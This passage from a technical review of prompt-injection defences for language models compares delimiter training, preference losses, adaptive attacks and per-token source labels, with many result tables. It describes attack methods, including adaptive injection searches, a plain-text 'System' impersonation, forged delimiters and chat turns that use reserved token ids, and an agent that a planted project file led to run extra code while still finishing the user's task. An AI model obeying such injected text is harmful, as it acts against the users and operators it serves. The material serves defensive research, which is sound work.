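DefensiveToken's vectors don't mark where the untrusted text is. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, also freeze the model, but they learn four delimiters and place them at the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. The training loss has two parts:

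loss = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*) − λ log σ(β *d*(*x*))

The first part of the training loss is StruQ's loss, and the second rewards the model for preferring the good answer, without comparing that preference with the original model's. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and β to 0.1. For clean examples, they used only the first part.

These settings make the second part of the loss small. Suppose log *p* is −20 for the good answer and −10 for the bad one, so that *d* is −10. The first part of the loss is then 20 and the second is 0.39. If training moves these log probabilities to −10 and −40, the first part falls to 10 and the second to 0.01, so nearly all of the improvement comes from making the good answer more likely.

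The choice of bad answer further weakens the second part. Zhao and colleagues use the undefended model's reply to the attacked input, whether or not the attack worked. If the model resisted the injection, its reply is also a good answer, but the loss still penalises it.

To test the placement, they put the same number of learned tokens at the start of the input and trained them with only the first part of the loss.

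| Model | Version | Answer quality | AlpacaFarm attacks | SEP attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | at the start | 27.6% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | at the boundaries | 34.5% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | at the boundaries, full loss | 35.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at the start | 27.5% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at the boundaries | 31.0% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at the boundaries, full loss | 31.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

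Moving the tokens to the boundaries helped far more than adding the second part of the loss. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of moving them, because the version with tokens at the start did surprisingly badly. DefensiveToken also puts its tokens at the start, and in LTBD's tests on Llama 3.1, the same two attacks succeeded against it only 0.5% and 2.8% of the time. LTBD's advantage over DefensiveToken on the second attack is less than one percentage point.

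### Real ids and lookalikes

A model that obeys its delimiters is safe only if attackers can't write them. The studies handle this in different ways.

| Method | Can the attacker place a real reserved id? | Closest imitation in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | no, the filter removes the spellings | near-copies of its own delimiters |
| SecAlign | no, the filter removes the spellings | a fake reply with imitation delimiters |
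| Meta-SecAlign | no, by assumption | fake delimiters and replies |
| Instruction hierarchy | not stated | announcements in plain text, such as a "system note" |
| DefensiveToken | no, by assumption | Alpaca's text headings, which these models don't use |
| LTBD | not stated, but probably not | copies of its own four delimiters |

LTBD is the hardest to classify. It tests an attack that surrounds the injection with forged delimiters in five arrangements, the most successful of which worked less than 0.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that the forged text lacks the authority of the learned vectors, but this makes sense only if the model received the forgeries as ordinary tokens. If the developer has added the delimiters to the vocabulary, a default tokenizer would convert the forged copies into the real tokens. The training data also included the same five arrangements, so the test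 doesn't show how the model would handle a new arrangement.

None of these papers reports how a defended model behaves when a reserved delimiter's real token id gets through in untrusted text. *StruQ* expects such an attack to work without its filter. *Meta-SecAlign* relies on "a well-written library" to keep every message inside its role, but the two tokenizer audits found that popular models do not meet this condition by default. If an operator runs a defended model with such a tokenizer, text in a web page could close the data message and open a genuine user turn. The training would then help the attacker, because it taught the model to obey genuine user turns.

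### Adaptive attacks

The tests so far mostly used fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, let the attack adapt to each defence. Their program proposes an injection, runs it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. They broke twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, including several that had originally reported almost no successful attacks. (Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors, had also worked on StruQ.)

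One attack on StruQ used a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a passage that goes at the start of the untrusted data and gets the defended model to output the attacker's chosen words. The attack succeeded in every case tested. An automatic search against Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 2% for the benchmark's fixed attacks.

Most of these attacks imitated a system message in plain words, and none needed reserved ids or exact copies of a delimiter. In one, the attacker began with the label "System", told the model that it was a helpful assistant, and said that the output software required the answer to start with a validation token, which was the word the attacker wanted.

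Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two defences offer no meaningful security against adaptive attackers. That conclusion is fair for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts against the same model. An attacker who has to plant a single web page and hope it works is in a weaker position, though if the model is open, they can search for a working attack in private first.

The failures probably occurred because the training used only a few simple kinds of injection. *LocalAlign* (2026) criticises both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign for this, and proposes generating harder examples that stay close to the correct response. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker trained on the defended model. This is a much better standard, but the tests cover only single-turn tasks without tools.

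### SecPO

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough reply. It keeps Meta-SecAlign's separate role for untrusted data but changes both the attacks used in training and the loss.

For each training example, one language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores how closely each response follows its injection. The highest-scoring injection becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest injection found. This search took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama-3.1-8B. The team then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without a new search.

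The change to the loss is small. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign compare the trained model with the original model on the attacked input, where the original often prefers the attacker's answer. SecPO compares it with the original model on the clean input *x*₀, which shows how an ideal defended model would respond:

loss = −log σ(β[*d*(*x*) − *d*₀(*x*₀)])

Suppose the original model's preference *d*₀ for the correct answer on the salesperson's email is −4 with the injection and 10 without it. Partway through training, the new model's preference is 5. With β = 0.1, the two losses apply to this example as follows.

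| Loss | Reference | β × (5 − reference) | Strength of the next correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| SecPO | 10 | −0.5 | 0.62 |

Under DPO, the update is weak because the model already prefers the desired response much more strongly than its reference does. SecPO's update is in the same direction but more than twice as large, because the model's preference is still weaker than it is on the email without the injection. The difference between the two updates is largest for examples where the injection changed the original model's preference most.

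The table shows what each change contributed on Qwen3.6-27B. An attack counts as successful if any of the attempts works.

| Attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger training attacks, DPO | Stronger training attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| SEP, tree search, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| SEP, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
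| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | not reported | 8.8% |

Nasr and colleagues used the genetic search against Meta-SecAlign, while SecPO's training used a different attack method, so the improvement is much better evidence than a fixed benchmark would be. The AgentDojo figure is limited because it covers only 80 cases, of which seven succeeded, and because every model in that test also had the user's request repeated after the tool results.

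The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Average scores on six tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following stayed within about half a point of the original model's, and the agent could still change its plans in response to harmless information from a tool. Injections written on images never succeeded against the defended model, though they succeeded at least 77% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. An encoder could not have blocked these injections, because text in an image never passes through the tokenizer.

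SecPO's attacker can't place a real reserved id either. Chen and colleagues assume that the library keeps untrusted text inside its role, and they allow the attacker only fake delimiters and replies. They also ran their main experiments with reasoning switched off, which is a significant gap because reasoning made Qwen3-8B much more likely to accept forged turns without reserved ids.

*SecOPD* (2026) covers reasoning models. The model being trained answers the attacked input, and the original model scores every token, including the reasoning, by how well it fits the clean input. With reasoning off, the genetic search still succeeded 86.7% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained on SecOPD's own data, compared with 34.4% when the training used SecPO's stronger injections. On DTaP, a set of agent tasks run with reasoning on, the same change in training data cut successful attacks from 48.4%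 to 15.5%. The quality of the training attacks seems to matter at least as much as the choice of loss.

On AgentDojo, *SecPO* also raised the average cost of finding a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which is still cheap if the target is a company's email or source code.

Most of the remaining attacks make an extra step look like part of the user's task. In one DTaP case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and a file in the project stated that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran a program that used MD5, an outdated hash function. The agent did both. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have seen the result they expected.

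## Marking every token with its source

The training methods in the previous section rely mainly on delimiters, which mark only the edges of a passage. A web page of 5,000 tokens may have just one delimiter at each end. The tokens between them have the same embeddings as they would in a user's request, so the model must infer their source from delimiters that may be thousands of tokens away. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, expect the signal from delimiters to fade in long texts.

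Each token can instead carry a source label. The software that assembles a prompt has a record of where each message came from, so it can send the model a second list of numbers alongside the token ids, with 0 for each token of the user's request and 1 for each token of the web page. Nothing written on the page can change these labels. But the server has to keep track of the sources until the tokens reach the model, and it loses them if it joins the whole conversation into one string before encoding it.

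### What models learn in place of roles

There is good evidence that training with delimiters alone can make a model less sensitive to roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. They then gave it system messages telling it to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence telling it to ignore that restriction. A model that recognises roles should refuse if the added sentence comes from the user and comply if it comes from the operator. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second, while the original model refused 100% and 74% of the time.

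To find out what models use instead, the team trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples without attacks. In each one, the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. For example, the system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical".

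The model learned to recognise kinds of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of TensorTrust extraction attacks it resisted from 33% to 96%. (TensorTrust is a collection of attacks from an online game about guarding a password.)

The retrained model favoured whatever came first. Putting a few harmless sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the operator's main instruction cut the model's accuracy on one simple attack from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the position numbers also weakened the instruction's effect.

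Wang and colleagues based a defence on these position numbers, which a model uses to measure how far apart two tokens are. The defence adds a gap between the system message and the user's message. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message normally starts at 9, but with a gap of 512 it starts at 521. Every user token is then 512 places further from every system token, while distances within each message stay the same. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted after training on the original examples.

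| Model | Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Delimiter embeddings also trained | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | hijacking | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Training the delimiters' embeddings barely helped. The gap helped more, though on Llama it helped less than the swapped examples, and it slightly weakened the defence against one other attack. The gap also labels tokens only indirectly. In a system message longer than 512 tokens, some tokens are as far apart as tokens on opposite sides of the gap, so the signal is probably weaker there.

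### A learned offset

Instructional segment embedding (ISE) labels tokens directly. Wu and colleagues give each of four sources (system, user, data and the model's own output) a learned vector, and add it to the embedding of every token from that source:

*x* = *e*(token) + *s*(source)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the four vectors contain 16,384 numbers in total. The model learns them during fine-tuning, along with its other parameters.

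On Llama-2-13B, the benefit depended on what else marked the sources. The table shows the average success rate of 17 kinds of injection.

| Training data | Section markers | Without offsets | With offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | text headings | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| ordinary | special tokens | 75.2% | 49.0% |
| includes injections | text headings | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| includes injections | special tokens | 0.3% | 0.2% |

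With ordinary training data, the offsets helped only when combined with special tokens. When the training data included injections, special tokens alone stopped nearly all attacks. Adding the offsets still helped against injections placed at both ends of the data, a type not used in training, and cut their average success rate from 17.1% to 9.7%.

Another test raises doubts about how the offsets work. On a Llama-3-8B model trained without injections, a plain injection succeeded 35.6% of the time without offsets and 17.8% with them. Deliberately giving the data the user's offset raised the rate only to 23.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on labelling the data correctly. Some training examples mixed data into the user's message, which may have blurred the distinction between the two labels. On a model whose training included injections, the wrong label had a larger effect,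 raising the rate from 13.0% to 23.1%.

### Separate tokens, or a rotation

A more thorough approach would give trusted and untrusted text entirely different tokens. The company Preamble has a US patent (12,118,471) on such incompatible token sets. The encoder for untrusted text could never produce a trusted token, whether a control token or an ordinary word. But the model would need a second set of embeddings, which for gpt-oss-120b would add about 579 million parameters to the input table alone. The model would also have to learn every word twice, from text with its sources marked, and ordinary web text has no such marks.

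Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, get a second set of embeddings without training one. They leave instruction tokens alone and rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The rotation takes the numbers in the vector two at a time:

(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Both vectors have length √10, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to learn what it means.

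A rotation may separate the sources better than an offset because it changes the direction of every vector by the same angle. The effect of an offset depends on the vector it is added to, as in this example with an offset of (0.2, 0.2).

| Original vector | Rotated | Change in direction | With offset | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 90° | (3.2, 1.2) | 2.1° |
| (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 90° | (−0.8, 2.2) | 6.6° |
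| (0.3, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.3) | 90° | (0.5, 0.3) | 12.5° |

A learned offset can grow during training, but its starting size matters in practice. In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) had to start their label vectors five times larger than usual on a Qwen model, because the model's internal vectors were so large that labels of the usual size hardly changed them.

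Rotation also preserves the angles between data tokens, so words with related meanings stay related. When Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best. A 180-degree rotation moves each vector further but only reverses it along the same line, which may be why it works less well.

The two methods also differ inside Llama-3.1-8B. At the embedding layer, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly with either method. In later layers, its accuracy on the offset model fell to roughly that of a model with no labels, while its accuracy on the rotated model stayed the highest of all, so the label evidently fades less when it starts as a rotation.

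### The separation score

To measure whether a model treats instructions and data differently, Zverev and colleagues use SEP, a set of 9,160 tasks. Each comes with a probe, an unrelated instruction whose answer contains a known word. The tester puts the probe once among the instructions, where the model should follow it, and once in the data, where it shouldn't. The separation score is

*S* = (probes followed as instructions but not as data) / (probes followed as instructions)

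Suppose a model follows 60 of 100 probes when they are instructions, and also follows 15 of those 60 when they are data. Its separation score is 45/60, or 75%. Its utility is 60%, the share it followed as instructions. The two figures should be read together, because a model may get a higher separation score by becoming worse at following any added instruction.

The comparison models had special tokens around each section and a prompt explaining which part was data. All the models had the same ordinary training, without any injections.

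| Model | Separation, no labels | Separation, offset | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, no labels | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

ASIDE raised the score of all six models in the study, by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The largest gain, on Mistral 7B, is the least convincing because the model's utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall to a brittle measure, since the model's score for general answer quality rose slightly. Even so, the model followed only about half as many genuine instructions of this kind as before.

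A further experiment tested whether the rotation causes the improvement. The researchers kept the text the same but removed the rotation from the embeddings of the probe's tokens. The model then followed the probe almost twice as often.

### Injections against ASIDE

The same models were also more resistant to prompt injection. These are average success rates over the six models.

| Attack set | No labels | ASIDE |
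|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, instructions hidden in text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, instructions hidden in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks at the end of the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks at both ends | 45% | 36% |

The effect behind these averages varied widely between models. ASIDE reduced the success rate of StruQ attacks at the end of the data from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 2 7B, the attacks at both ends worked slightly more often with ASIDE than without it.

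Attacks in which the user tries to override the operator are harder to stop. ASIDE lowered the attack success rate by 8.6 percentage points on TensorTrust and 9.4 on Gandalf, another password game. It made little difference on Purple, where the attacker tries to make the model output the word "purple", and none on average on RuLES, a set of simple rules that the model must follow. On RuLES, at least 65% of attacks still succeeded against every ASIDE model. These attacks were all fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well ASIDE would resist attackers who adapt to it, like those who broke StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

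Offsets gave almost no benefit in this study, which conflicts with Wu and colleagues' results. Both teams trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary data and tested the same four attacks, placed at the end of the input data. Offsets cut the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 33.7% in Wu and colleagues' study, but only from 45.3% to 44.2% in the later one. The gap could reflect bias, since the later team designed the competing method, or differences in training data and prompts.

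### Labels at every layer

Both methods label a token once, before the first layer. Kariyappa and Suh add a label again at each layer, using a different learned vector every time:

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ + *s*ⱼ(*k*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the vector for token *i* entering layer *j*, and *k*ᵢ is the token's privilege level. The method, augmented intermediate representations (AIR), also adds a label after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and three levels, the labels add 33 × 3 × 4,096, or about 400,000, parameters (0.005% of the model).

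Unlike ASIDE's models, these were trained on injections. All three kinds of marking stopped nearly all hand-written attacks. They differed in how well they stopped GCG, the gradient-based attack from the previous section, which here optimised 100 tokens of nonsense.

| Model | Training | Delimiters | Offset | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | good answers only | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
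| Qwen2.5 7B | good answers only | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | good answers only | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

AIR did best in every row, allowing about 1.4 to 9 times fewer successful attacks than the next best method. (The paper gives the lower figure as 1.6, which doesn't match its last result.) Offsets did better than delimiters on the two larger models but worse on the smallest, which suggests that their benefit varies from model to model. Results for the two kinds of training can't be compared, because the attacker had 200 optimisation steps against DPO and 50 against the other kind.

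In the experiment, system and user instructions share the top of the three levels, data has the second, and the model's own reply has the third. The experiment therefore tests only the boundary between instructions and data, and doesn't show whether AIR would help a model rank an operator above a user.

### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each role its own sequence instead of putting all the roles into one. The model reads something like a table, with a column for each role and a row for each step. At every step it can read a new token from the user and write one of its own, so it can start answering before the user has finished. Each column has its own position numbers and learned offset, and the format doesn't need markers between turns.

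The main aim was speed, but the team also tested security on two small models without training them on attacks.

| Attack set | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ attacks at the end of the data | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| TensorTrust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

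The gains are large, but attacks still succeed far too often for the method to be relied on as a defence. Separate streams don't isolate the roles, because each stream can still attend to everything that came earlier in the others. The model has to read the user's text to answer it, and that text can still influence its behaviour. Su and colleagues suggest one-way connections between some streams as future work.

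### What each method costs

| Method | Extra parameters for labels | Training in the security tests | Levels in the tests | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position gap | none | LoRA on a small set of examples | 2 | accuracy on a password task fell from 98% to 96% |
| ISE | one vector per source | full fine-tuning | up to 4 | little change, or up to 4.1 points better |
| ASIDE | none | full fine-tuning | 2 | little change, except on Mistral |
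| AIR | one vector per level and layer | two rounds of fine-tuning | 3 | usually little change, worst case 4.2% lower |
| Separate streams | one vector per stream | fine-tuning on converted conversations | 3 | similar or better |

Fine-tuning a model with ASIDE took at most two to three hours on eight high-end processors, far less than pretraining takes. But the published experiments mostly start from models with no chat training. A developer who wants to label the tokens of a finished chat model would have to repeat enough of its later training to keep its other abilities. Separate streams need the most new work, because they require changes to the serving software and training conversations in which several parties write at once. Such conversations are scarce, so Su and colleagues generated them with other language models.

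*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require retraining. As a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors that it uses to process later tokens, and the method edits these vectors according to the source of each passage. Someone still has to mark where each passage came from, and the paper lists reducing the method's side effects as future work.

Offsets extend easily to more levels, since each new source needs only one more vector. It is less obvious how to extend rotations. A developer could turn a third kind of text by 45 degrees, but smaller angles separated the sources less well in the Qwen3-8B test. It may be better to work on four numbers at a time. ASIDE turns (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) into (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃), and a third source could use (−*x*₃, *x*₄, *x*₁, −*x*₂), which is at right angles to both the original vector and ASIDE's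 rotated one. Zverev and colleagues leave designs with more than two levels to future work.

### Forged control tokens

Edelman and colleagues object that the papers on role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams report better resistance to injections but don't test forged special tokens. The omission is serious because a model could combine its labels with the structural cues that forged turns exploit. Some tests come close, such as Wu and colleagues' fake replies with misspelled or altered headings, but these imitated a simple exercise format rather than a modern chat template.

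Yang and colleagues partly fill the gap by testing three released models from the same base model and training run: one without labels, one with offsets and one with ASIDE. The table gives results first with standard tokenization, which turns forged markers into reserved ids, and then with nameless tokenization, which doesn't.

| Measure | Standard, no labels | Standard, offset | Standard, ASIDE | Nameless, no labels | Nameless, offset | Nameless, ASIDE |
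|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attacks | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% | 86.1% | 85.5% | 74.7% |
| Injection with no markers | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged user turn | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Forged system turn | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 63.2% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped almost every attack, even when the forged markers were encoded as reserved ids. This was much better than its results on the StruQ attacks would suggest, but accuracy fell by 11.4 points. The design of the test may explain some of that loss. In one of the three tasks, the user's message contained both a passage and a question about it. If the software labelled the whole message as data, a model trained not to act on data might not answer the question. An operator would have to label such questions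 as instructions, which is possible only if they arrive separately from the passage.

The offset model still needed a safe encoder, because reserved ids let 26.0% of the forged user turns through. But the encoder made forged system turns three times as successful, a side effect that also appeared in several ordinary models. An operator who adds source labels therefore has to test them together with the encoder.

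These results come from one base model, short classification and question-answering tasks, and attacks fixed in advance. The forged conversations that worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 were longer than these attacks and matched the surrounding template more closely. Running them against the released ASIDE model would be a much harder test of its labels.
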